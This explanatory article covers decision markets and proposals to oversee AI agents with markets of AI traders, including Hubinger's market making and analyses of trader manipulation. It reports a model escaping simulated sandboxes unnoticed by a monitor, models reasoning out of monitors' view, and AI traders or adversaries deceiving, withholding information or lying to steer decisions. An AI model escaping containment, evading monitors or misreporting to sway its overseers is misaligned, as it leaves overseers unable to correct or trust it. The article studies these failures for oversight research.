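# Decision markets among AI agents as a way to oversee AI, and how they fail

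## What a decision market is and how it picks an action

A decision market is a set of betting markets that an organisation uses to choose between actions. Each action has its own market, where traders bet on what would happen if the organisation took it. The organisation compares the prices, takes one of the actions, and pays out only the bets on that action. It cancels the other bets and returns the money. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this arrangement in the 1990s as a way to get advice from anyone who knows something relevant. In the version for AI oversight, the traders are AI agents, and the action they bet on may come from another AI system.

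Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's server finds a security hole and proposes two patches for it, A and B. The company can install only one, and it counts the installation a success if the server has no outage in the next 30 days. The true chance of success is 0.80 with patch A and 0.75 with patch B, but nobody at the company knows these numbers. Other AI agents can read the code and the test logs, and some of them may have a good idea of the odds. The company, here the decision maker, wants their estimates and is willing to pay for honest ones.

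### Prediction markets and scoring rules

The simplest tool for this is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if the authorities confirm avian flu in the United States before a certain date, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain by buying the contract below 30 cents or selling it above 30 cents. These trades push the price towards the traders' estimates, so one can read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. At settlement, after the deadline, someone establishes what happened and the operator pays out the contracts accordingly.

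Such prices have a good record as forecasts. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange for political bets, came closer to the result of US presidential elections than the major polls did in 451 of 596 cases. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in six of eight cases.

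A market needs more than one trader. With a single forecaster, the company could ask for a probability and pay according to its accuracy, but it would have to choose the payment formula carefully. Suppose the forecaster believes that patch B has a 0.75 chance of success. An obvious formula pays a dollar times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 0.75 earns 75 cents after a success and 25 cents after an outage. Under this formula the forecaster does best by reporting 1.00, because the average payment rises with the reported probability.

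A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this defect. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a rule is proper if the forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two such rules dominate the literature. Write rᵢ for the probability that the forecaster reports for outcome i, aᵢ for a constant, and b for a positive number that sets the size of the payments. If outcome i happens, the forecaster receives

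- under the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950: sᵢ = aᵢ + b(2rᵢ − Σₖ rₖ²)
- under the logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good introduced in 1952: sᵢ = aᵢ + b ln rᵢ

Under the logarithmic rule for a yes-or-no event, a forecaster with belief p who reports r has an expected payment, leaving out the constants, of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so an honest report maximizes the expected payment. Under the quadratic rule with b = 1, a false report lowers the expected payment by 2(r − p)², so the loss is small for a small lie and much larger for a big one. For the forecaster who believes 0.75, the expected payments are as follows, with b = 1 and the constants at zero.

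| Report | Naive formula | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | 0.625 | 0.625 | −0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | minus infinity |

The −0.56 and −0.65 in the last column are not a problem, because a large enough constant aᵢ makes both positive. No constant can do that for the report of 1.00, because the forecaster loses an infinite amount if an outage follows. The argument assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about the average amount of money. Forecasting sites use both rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open grades its users with the quadratic (Brier) score and Metaculus with the logarithmic one.

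### The automated market maker

A scoring rule gives a single forecaster a reason to report an honest estimate. If the company asks five forecasters, it gets five estimates and no agreed way to merge them. An ordinary exchange would produce a single price, but a trader there can buy only if somebody else wants to sell. Hanson gives the example of a question on which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody sensible will bet against the informed person, so no trade takes place and the information stays hidden.

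In Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, forecasters take turns revising one shared forecast. The operator posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast if they agree to receive the score of their own forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced. A trader who moves the forecast from r_old to r_new therefore receives sᵢ(r_new) − sᵢ(r_old) if outcome i happens. Since the trader can't change the earlier forecast, they earn the most on average by maximizing the expected score of their own, which under a strictly proper rule means reporting what they believe. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added up, so the operator pays a hundred traders no more in total than it would pay one trader who made the same overall change.

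Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if honest reporting is each trader's best choice. Market scoring rules have this property only "myopically", meaning for each trade considered alone. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who expects to trade again may bluff, pushing the price the wrong way to profit later from the mistakes this leads other traders to make.

People who trade usually prefer contracts and prices to scores, and the same mechanism can take that form. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and trades at it, with the decision maker's money behind it. In the logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, worked out in detail, the program offers one contract for each of m possible outcomes, and each contract pays $1 if its outcome happens. The program keeps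 count of the number qᵢ of each contract that traders hold, and computes a cost function and a set of prices:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₘ/b))

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₘ/b))

A trader whose order changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The prices always add up to 1, as probabilities should. Each purchase of a contract raises its price a little, so a large order costs more per contract than a small one. If all the counts start at zero, all the prices start equal. The operator can set different opening prices by starting the counts at unequal numbers.

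The parameter b controls how far a given trade moves the price. If a contract stands at 20 cents, an order for ten raises the price to 40 cents with b = 10, to 21.6 cents with b = 100, and to less than 20.2 cents with b = 1,000. The parameter also sets the most the decision maker can lose to the traders. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b more art than science. Even so, *Evidence Markets* (2026), a proposal for markets in which traders submit evidence along with their bets, still treats the rule as the standard design to build on.

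### Conditional markets and the decision rule

The company needs a separate estimate, for each patch, of the chance of "no outage in the next 30 days". It gets these estimates from conditional markets, whose trades stand only if the company takes a stated action. A single prediction market would not help much, because its price would mix the chances under patch A and patch B, weighted by the traders' guesses about which patch the company will install.

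Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, explains the device with an election. Traders bet on whether the Democrats will win the presidency, and the operator cancels every trade unless Hillary Clinton is the nominee. A sensible trader therefore considers only the scenarios in which she is nominated. A price of 60 cents means that, in the traders' judgement, the Democrats win in about 60% of those scenarios. The price estimates P(win | Clinton), the probability of a win given Clinton's nomination. Traders can make the same kind of bet without refunds by exchanging tickets. For the patches, they would exchange a ticket that pays $1 "if the company installs B and there is no outage" for some fraction of a ticket that pays $1 "if the company installs B". If the company installs A, both tickets are worthless and nobody has gained or lost by the exchange.

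The company opens two conditional markets with b = 100, one for each patch. The contract on success with A opens at 0.80, which matches the true probability. The contract on success with B opens at 0.20, far below the true probability of 0.75. (To get this opening price, the market maker starts B's failure contracts about 139 ahead of its success contracts.) An AI agent that has studied patch B and puts its chance of success at 0.75 buys success contracts in B's market until the price reaches 0.75. It buys about 248 contracts for about $116, an average of 47 cents each, with the price rising from 20 cents for the first contract to 75 cents for the last.

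If the company installs A, the market maker voids B's market, cancelling every trade in it and returning the trader's $116. The trader then makes no profit, however good the estimate was. If the company installs B, the trade stands and everyone waits 30 days. If the server runs without an outage, the 248 contracts pay $248 and the trader makes $132. If it goes down, the contracts pay nothing and the trader loses the $116. If the company installs B and the true chance of no outage is 0.75, the trade earns about $70 on average. The logarithmic scoring rule gives the same two results, since 100 ln(0.75/0.20) is 132 and 100 ln(0.25/0.80) is −116.

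To choose a patch from the prices, the company needs a decision rule, which *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, defines as a function that takes the final prices of all the conditional markets and returns a probability for each action. Often the rule gives one action a probability of 1. The simplest such rule is the max rule, which always takes the action with the best predicted outcome. In the example, the max rule picks patch A at the opening prices of 0.80 and 0.20, and still picks A after the purchase, at 0.80 and 0.75. That is the right choice, and B's trader gets the refund. The company would install B only after further trading. For example, an agent that thinks it has found a fault in patch A could sell A's contract down to 0.60, and the max rule would pick B at closing prices of 0.60 and 0.75.

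Hanson's own examples use more cautious rules. In one, the charter of an imaginary firm, OldTek, ties the chief executive's job to two markets in the firm's shares, one conditional on the chief executive being dismissed and the other on the chief executive staying. The board must dismiss the chief executive only if the share price given dismissal is "clearly higher". The charter might define this as a gap between the best offer to buy in one market and the best offer to sell in the other that lasts for 90% of the final week of the quarter. In another example, a central bank runs three markets, on raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone, with a contract that pays in proportion to an index of growth, inflation and unemployment. A conditional market can thus estimate the average of any quantity that somebody can measure afterwards, not just the chance of a yes-or-no event.

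### From Hanson's proposal to futarchy

Hanson first posted the idea on 25 April 1996, and in *My Best Idea* (2026) he describes it as a combination of two older ones. Economists had long known that speculative markets gather scattered information well, and decision theorists that information is valuable mainly for the choices it can improve. The most useful markets would therefore be on the results of specific choices, but most prediction market enthusiasts wanted to bet on topics in the news.

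Hanson (1999) gave a talk, *Decision Markets*, in the same year that a short article of that name appeared. He presented decision markets as a reform of the "policy-advice industry", by which he meant the media, academics and advocates who tell governments what their choices will lead to. His slides paired choices with outcomes: who runs a company with its share price, school vouchers with test scores, and gun control with crime. For each pair, a market would estimate the outcome given the choice, and the public would learn to defer to the price.

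Futarchy, which Hanson proposed in 2000, would use such markets to choose government policies. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, such as gross domestic product with additions for leisure, health or the environment, and have it measured afterward. Speculators would bet on the value of that measure under each proposed policy and under the status quo. Under the basic rule in Hanson's *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected national welfare. This is the same kind of decision rule as the company's rule for patches.

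Practice lagged well behind. Since 1996, the Iowa exchange had run markets whose prices implied each party's expected vote share against different opponents. That year's prices indicated that Bob Dole, the Republican nominee, was a weak candidate against Bill Clinton. Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have priced trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy. It ended in July 2003, after opponents labelled it "Terrorism Futures". By Hanson's account, trials of decision markets inside organisations began only in the last few years.

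### When the price drives the choice

Most of the evidence that betting markets are accurate comes from markets that did not affect the events people were betting on. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who published the first formal analysis of the incentives in decision markets in 2010, compared such a market to a camera and a decision market to an engine. A bet on patch B can change which patch the company installs, while a bet on rain does not change the weather.

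This alters the trader's position in two ways. First, every forecast in a prediction market can eventually be checked against the outcome, but in a decision market only the forecasts for the chosen action can. If the company installs A, nobody will find out how the server would have performed with B. Second, Chen and colleagues note that a trader's expected score in a prediction market is fixed once it makes its forecast, whereas in a decision market it can change until the market closes, because later trades can still affect which action the decision maker takes and so which bets count. Strictly proper scoring rules were not designed for this situation, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) lists a family of impossibility results about scoring reports that are used to make a decision.

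The company is right to follow its two prices only if three conditions hold. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson named a potential problem for each: incentives to bias the price, "decision selection bias" and thin markets.

The traders must report their true beliefs. If an agent believes patch B has a 0.75 chance of success, moving B's price to 0.75 must be its best strategy, regardless of how that affects the company's choice or what else the agent wants.

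The prices must measure the effect of each action. B's price estimates how often the server stays up in the cases where the company installs B. The company wants to know how likely the server would be to stay up if it chose to install B, and the price measures this only if the two probabilities are equal.

There must also be enough informed trading. Some agent must know that B's opening price of 0.20 is wrong, find it worthwhile to work that out, and be able to put up the $116 needed to correct it.

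## Proposals to oversee AI systems with markets of AI traders

The company with two patches to choose from could let AI traders choose one through a decision market, or it could ask them to check another AI system. For example, if the agent that wrote patch A claims that the patch never touches customer records, other agents could bet on whether an expert who reads the code will agree. An ordinary prediction market is enough for this kind of audit because the company isn't comparing actions.

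When a market is used to choose a patch, a bet on how the server runs with patch B can settle only if the company installs B. When a market is used to audit B, traders bet on what an expert will find in it, and those bets can settle even if B is never installed, since the expert can still read it. This difference disappears if, for example, the company installs a patch only when its audit price is above 0.95 and pays an expert to read only installed patches. A trader's bet then affects whether the patch is installed, and bets on rejected patches never settle, so the audit has become a decision market with two actions, install and reject.

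### Why use AI traders for oversight

People can't check everything AI agents do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, often with other agents, and that an emergency stop is of little use once an agent has done something irreversible. Developers therefore often have one AI system monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

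Monitoring AI systems is getting harder, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of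 the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

Compared with a monitor, a market could reward the agent that finds a problem first and give a probability instead of a yes or no. It would also let several systems correct each other's estimates. It would not give its traders access to anything that a monitor can't see.

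The traders would have to be good forecasters, which now looks realistic. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. In the *Prediction Arena* benchmark (2026), language models trade with real money on Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket.

### Hubinger's market making

Later work on auditing with markets builds on a blog post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *AI safety via market making* (2020). The post proposes a variant of debate, an older idea in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In Hubinger's version, one model, M, predicts what a human will end up thinking about a question, and the other, Adv (for "adversary"), earns a reward for arguments that change M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, one round of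 training goes as follows.

1. M reads the question and states p₁, the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end.
2. Adv writes an argument that should move M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction, p₂. Adv then writes another argument, and the two continue until M's predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.
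5. The developer adjusts both models to reduce their losses. At step t these are

M's loss: −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule, with the human's final opinion in place of an outcome. M therefore does best by predicting that opinion accurately at every step. After training, the developer keeps M to answer questions and discards Adv.

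Suppose the question is whether patch A is safe to install. M starts at 0.80. Adv points to a memory leak in the test logs, and M drops to 0.30, so Adv earns 0.50. Adv then points out that the leak occurs only in a module the company has switched off, which raises M to 0.75 and earns Adv another 0.45. No further argument moves M, and the human, after reading both arguments, also gives 0.75. M's losses for its three predictions are 0.57, 0.99 and 0.56. With enough training on questions like this, M should learn to anticipate both arguments and predict 0.75 from the start.

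The market in the name is an analogy to a prediction market in which a small trader can also influence the event. If "yes" costs 40 cents and the trader can raise its probability to 0.70, a dollar spent on "yes" returns $1.75 on average. If the trader can instead lower the probability to 0.10, a dollar spent on "no" returns $1.50 on average. The trader profits from any change, and a larger change in the same direction brings more profit. A stable price must therefore already reflect everything the trader could do. In Hubinger's scheme, M sets the price, Adv is the trader, and Adv influences the event through arguments.

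Training should therefore converge when no argument can change M's answer. That answer then approximates what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument, even if nobody has yet made those arguments. Hubinger considers this at least as good a target as debate, where the human hears only the best case for each of two competing answers. The same method works for open questions if M gives a probability distribution over the possible answers.

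### Why each step must be myopic

The scheme works only if Adv is myopic, meaning that it considers only the payoff from its next argument. Suppose Adv knows of two faults in the patch and has a good answer to each. A myopic Adv puts both faults into one argument, because that moves M furthest at that step, and then gives both answers. If M goes from 0.80 to 0.20 and back to 0.75, Adv earns 1.15. An Adv that plans ahead would reveal one fault, answer it, and then reveal the other. If M goes from 0.80 to 0.40, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.75, Adv earns 1.51 from the same facts. An earlier scheme by Katja Grace, which paid a liar for information that changed the buyer's mind, had the same weakness. Paul Christiano gave up on that scheme because the liar could split its information into ever smaller pieces.

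M must be myopic too. Reading a prediction can change what people believe, so an M that planned ahead might choose predictions that made the human easier to predict.

Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage over debate. Debate needs models that optimise only for the current debate, since a model that also optimises for later ones might behave well in training in order to misbehave after release. Checking for this means telling how far ahead a model plans, which is hard. Market making needs models that don't plan beyond a single step, and it should be easier to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all. The human would inspect the inner workings of both models, with M as an assistant, and penalise any sign of planning beyond one step.

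### Objections and replies

The human may settle on a false answer, for example if a wrong argument about the code is convincing and the correct rebuttal is too technical to follow. M then gets a good score for predicting the human's mistake. To discourage lying, Hubinger would attach to each argument a copy of the model that wrote it, which Adv can question and inspect in later steps. If Adv shows that an earlier argument was a lie, M's prediction moves back and Adv earns a reward. This deters only lies that inspection can detect, and it does nothing about false arguments that Adv believes. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the human had heard every reply. One commenter described an extreme case in which Adv's first argument persuades the human to stop reading, which makes M's prediction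 perfectly stable.

Adv may also earn more by withholding information. Another commenter imagined a long row of coins and a human who has to say how many show heads but can look at only one coin at a time. M and Adv can see them all. The human counts the heads among the coins they have seen and assumes that half of the others are heads. If Adv always revealed every coin, M would learn to give the correct total immediately, and Adv would earn nothing. If Adv instead reveals a random coin some of the time and otherwise reveals nothing, M can't predict which coins the human will see. Each new coin then moves M's prediction by about half a head, and Adv keeps earning.

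Hubinger replied that such an Adv is not myopic in the intended sense, because it considers how its own habits have shaped M's predictions. A properly myopic Adv would treat M as fixed and choose the best argument for the current step. The commenter then asked how to train such a model. Hubinger answered that some standard methods would at least not discourage this kind of myopia, but that guaranteeing it would take additional constraints, and nobody knew whether these would work.

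A third objection is that market making handles long arguments less well than debate. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side claims a total and a subtotal for each half of the list. The other side says which subtotal is wrong, and the two repeat this on that half, so they reach a single number in 10 steps. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a subtotal and needs to see all 1,023 additions. In complexity theory, debate corresponds to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Market making corresponds to NP, the problems whose answer is easy to check given a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

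Hubinger's solution was to let Adv cite M's predictions. Adv could then argue that M predicts x for the first half of the list and y for the second, so the total is x + y. If M is right about every shorter list, Adv can correct any wrong total with this one-line argument. M is right about lists of one number, because the human can check those directly, so by induction it should learn to be right about lists of any length.

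The commenter objected that the human would be trusting predictions they can't verify, and that these predictions can support each other in a circle. For example, M's argument for "8 − 5 = 2" might rely on its prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and its argument for that prediction might rely on the subtraction. The solution works when every question breaks down into simpler ones, as sums do. The question of whether a patch is safe may not break down that way.

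M may also be asked questions that take people longer to settle than any in its training. A commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Asked what would happen if humans put such a question to their AI adviser in an emergency, Hubinger guessed that a scaled-up model trained with then-current methods would deceive them. Hubinger proposed market making as a good target for training but gave no assurance that training would reach it.

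### A test with existing models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified form of market making on 16 language models. They attribute Hubinger's post to Cameron Holmes, but the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) correctly credits Hubinger.

In each trial the same model played both market maker and trader. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. This threshold is loose enough that the sequence 0.45, 0.55, 0.64 counts as settled, although it crosses from "no" to "yes".

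The questions came from five benchmarks with known answers, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuition and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
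|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Gains varied widely between models. Llama's average gain of 5 points on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17, while the other three Llama models gained 1 point on average. Each of the two open-weight GPT models lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models gain most, because small models can't make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve.

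Part of the gain may come from repeated attempts rather than from the trader, because the baseline is the model's first answer and the model then gets up to nine more. The experiment also left out most of what makes Hubinger's scheme a market. No money changed hands, and the researchers prompted the models without training them on the two losses. They assumed that both sides took part in good faith, so the results do not show how well the method works with a deceptive trader. A trader that is the same model as the market maker is also likely to miss the same errors.

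### Betting on another model's answers

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a small experiment in which AI systems bet imaginary money. Six language models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each of the six would answer each question correctly. In half of the runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked.

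Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The bettors improved more over the four rounds, from 75.3% to 87.2%, compared with 79.4% to 82.3% for the others.

The size of the bets was more informative. Of the 871 bets of up to 1,000 coins, 74% were right, compared with 99% (all but two) of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more. A reviewer could use bet size to decide which answers to check by hand.

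The payment rule does not explain this pattern very well. A bettor with too few coins to bet the maximum every time would win the most on average by betting 100,000 on each of the surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. The models mostly bet amounts in between. A strictly proper scoring rule would have given them a clearer reason to reveal how sure they were.

The bettors also saw only each question and a short description of each model, not the model's answer, so they could not audit its work. Four of the six models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. The bettors may therefore have improved only by learning which models were good. Every bet was at even odds with the experimenter, so there was no market price either.

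### Recursive information markets

Auditors could also sell information about an AI system's work. But a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. One solution is to have an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that this arrangement still rewards half-truths.

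In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. A seller knows a claim that would raise this to 0.4, and some context that would bring it back down to 0.2. Suppose the seller's pay depends on how useful the buyer finds the information after reading it, measured by the expected gain in the buyer's logarithmic score. The claim alone is worth 0.31 and the claim with its context only 0.04, so the seller leaves out the context.

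For markets in existing information, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose recursive inspection. Before buying a claim, the buyer's agent can return to the market for information about the claim, then for information about that information, down to a fixed depth. It keeps everything it buys for later decisions. They prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that uses only purchased information at each step.

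To train AI systems, they propose a mechanism that generalises Hubinger's. Copies of one model take turns adding information until no copy expects to gain by adding more. Write dₙ for the decision the human would make after the first n pieces of information, U for the value of a decision, and cₙ for the cost of the nth piece. The copy that supplied that piece receives

Rₙ = E[U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁) | everything revealed] − cₙ

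Hubinger's Adv earns a reward for any change in M's prediction, whereas these copies are paid only for changes that improve the prediction as judged by its final value. Suppose, for the same event, that information is free. If one copy reveals only the claim, the prediction moves from 0.1 to 0.4, and a second copy can then add the context, which brings it to 0.2. The first copy loses 0.05 because it moved the prediction further from 0.2, and the second earns 0.09 for the correction. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts. In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably overturn, and the others add nothing.

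The mechanism can still suppress the truth when defending it takes a lot of work. Suppose a true argument shows that patch B is better, but a simple reply seems to refute it, and answering that reply would take a long analysis. The copy that could make the true argument predicts the reply and withholds the argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example of this kind and hope to prove that the resulting harm can never exceed the effort needed for the defence. They have built a server that runs recursive inspection, but they have not tested the training mechanism on deceptive models. As in Hubinger's scheme, the final judgment rests on a human's opinion rather than an observed outcome.

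### Markets that choose an action

None of these designs is a strict decision market, because none chooses an action by comparing the prices of conditional markets. The same is true of most related work from 2026. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language models trade on a prediction market platform originally built for people. *MarketBench* (2026) tests agents that bid for tasks, and concludes that their bids are unreliable because they know too little about their own abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to reward AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, for example by scoring them against each other, but does not use a market. Rubi Hudson's proposal for competing AI forecasters comes closer, because the decision maker uses their forecasts to choose an action, but the forecasters do not trade.

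One prototype does meet the definition. Programmers built *Futarchy*, a project on the ETHGlobal site, at the Open Agents hackathon and named it after Hanson's proposal. It is meant for organisations that hold their money on a blockchain and vote on how to use it. Each proposal gets two markets in a measurable result, such as the size of the treasury at a later date. One market is conditional on the proposal passing and the other on its failing. AI agents forecast both results and trade with an automated market maker. When trading closes, the software compares each market's average price over a period of time and carries out the option with the higher average, without a human vote. It later reads the actual result and pays the traders in the chosen market.

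The design works the same way whoever wrote the proposal, so a company could use it to approve or reject an AI agent's actions. The prototype runs on a test network, where the coins have no value. Hanson's market maker refunds cancelled trades in full, but in the prototype, according to the project's description, the losing branch "voids at half collateral". If this means that every cancelled contract pays 50 cents, a trader who bought at 70 cents loses 20 cents when the other option wins, which gives it a reason to push the decision towards the option it bet on.

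## Why traders gain by steering the decision

Because of the refund rule, even an AI agent that wants only trading profit has an interest in which patch the company installs. If the agent knows something about patch B that the market doesn't, it can profit from that knowledge only if the company installs B. It may therefore gain by making B look like the better choice, even when it knows that A is better.

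### One expert with a strictly proper score

The problem arises even with a single forecaster and no market. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm describe an expert who reports the chance of success for each of two actions. The decision maker takes the action with the higher reported chance (the max rule), then scores the expert's forecast for that action. The expert knows that the true chances are 0.50 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. The score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual result.

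If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected score is 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70. Suppose the expert instead reports 0.20 for the first action and tells the truth about the second. The decision maker then takes the second action, and the expected score is

1 + 0.25 log₁₀ 0.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ 0.756

The expert's lie moves the decision maker from an action that succeeds half the time to one that succeeds a quarter of the time. It raises the expert's pay by 8%, because the second action's result is easier to predict and scoring rules pay more for confident forecasts that prove correct. Nobody can catch the lie, because it concerns the action that the decision maker didn't take.

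An expert who can steer the decision will steer it towards the action with the highest G(p), the expected score of an honest report on an action whose true chance of success is p. For every strictly proper scoring rule, G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. If the rule is also symmetric, meaning that it treats success and failure alike, then G(p) = G(1 − p), so G falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5 and is lowest at 0.5. Whenever both actions are more likely to fail than to succeed, the expert therefore expects a higher score from the worse one. Othman and Sandholm concluded that no symmetric scoring rule makes an expert honest under the max rule, and both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule are symmetric. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that a symmetric quadratic score would suit a decision maker who wanted the action whose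 probability of success is farthest from 0.5, a decision rule they call strange.

Scores that pay more for success than for failure can get a single expert to point out the best action, but even these scores can't give the expert a positive reason to be honest about every action. For example, two experts might both put patch A's chance at 0.80, while one puts B's chance at 0.20 and the other at 0.30. With either report for B, the company installs A, and both experts expect the same results from A. Reporting 0.20 for B therefore has the same expected pay, x, for both experts, and reporting 0.30 has the same expected pay, y, for both. For honesty to have the higher expected pay for each expert, x would have to be greater than y for the first and less than y for the second, which is impossible.

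Othman and Sandholm proved this for every deterministic decision rule, one that always takes the same action at the same prices. Chen and colleagues later extended the result to every rule that ever gives an action zero probability.

### Overstating an action that the market has underpriced

The incentives get worse with several traders. A market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, so a trader who can steer the decision prefers the action that the previous forecast got most wrong.

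Othman and Sandholm's example has the same numbers as the two patches. The prices are 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, and the true chances are 0.80 and 0.75. They use a scoring rule that would make a single expert recommend the better patch: a report of p earns p − p²/2 after a success and −p²/2 after a failure. If the true chance is q, a trader who moves the price from r_old to r_new earns on average

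½(q − r_old)² − ½(q − r_new)²

provided the company takes that action.

Suppose the last trader before the close knows all the true chances. If it honestly raises B to 0.75, the company installs A, the market maker voids the trade, and the trader earns nothing. If it raises B to just above 0.80, the company installs B, which has a 0.75 chance of success, instead of A, which has a 0.80 chance. The trader earns 0.151 for correcting the old price and loses 0.001 for overshooting the true chance, a net gain of 0.15. In the logarithmic market of the earlier sections, with b = 100, the same lie earns about $69.

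Chen and Kash call this manipulation "safe". If later trades put A back in front, the liar gets a refund, and if B stays in front, the liar expects a profit.

Later traders have no reason to undo it either. Suppose A is priced at 0.80 and B at 0.81, and the next trader also knows the true chances. If it lowers B to 0.75, the company installs A and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If it lowers B to just above 0.80, B stays the favourite and the trader can earn about 35 cents. Since A's price is already right, every profitable trade for this trader leaves B in front. The market can therefore keep favouring the wrong patch no matter how many well-informed traders take part.

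No strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule there are always some prices and beliefs at which a trader gains by getting a worse action selected. Suppose action A's price is correct, and action B is only slightly worse than A but priced far too low. An honest trader earns nothing, because A is still selected and its price was already correct. Pushing B's price just above A's gets B selected and earns the full reward for correcting a large error, minus a penalty for overshooting. As B's true chance of success approaches A's, the penalty shrinks to zero but the reward does not. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites this result when it describes basing real decisions on market prices as a hard problem.

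The damage depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule it has no limit, because the reward for correcting a price grows without bound as that price approaches zero. A trader could profit by promoting a patch that works 10% of the time over one that works 90% of the time, although the worse patch's price would have to start below about one in a billion. The harm is still large at less extreme prices. If B is priced at 0.05 but has a true chance of 0.30, and A has a true chance of 0.60, a trader with b = 100 earns about $14 by pushing B's price above A's, which halves the chance of success.

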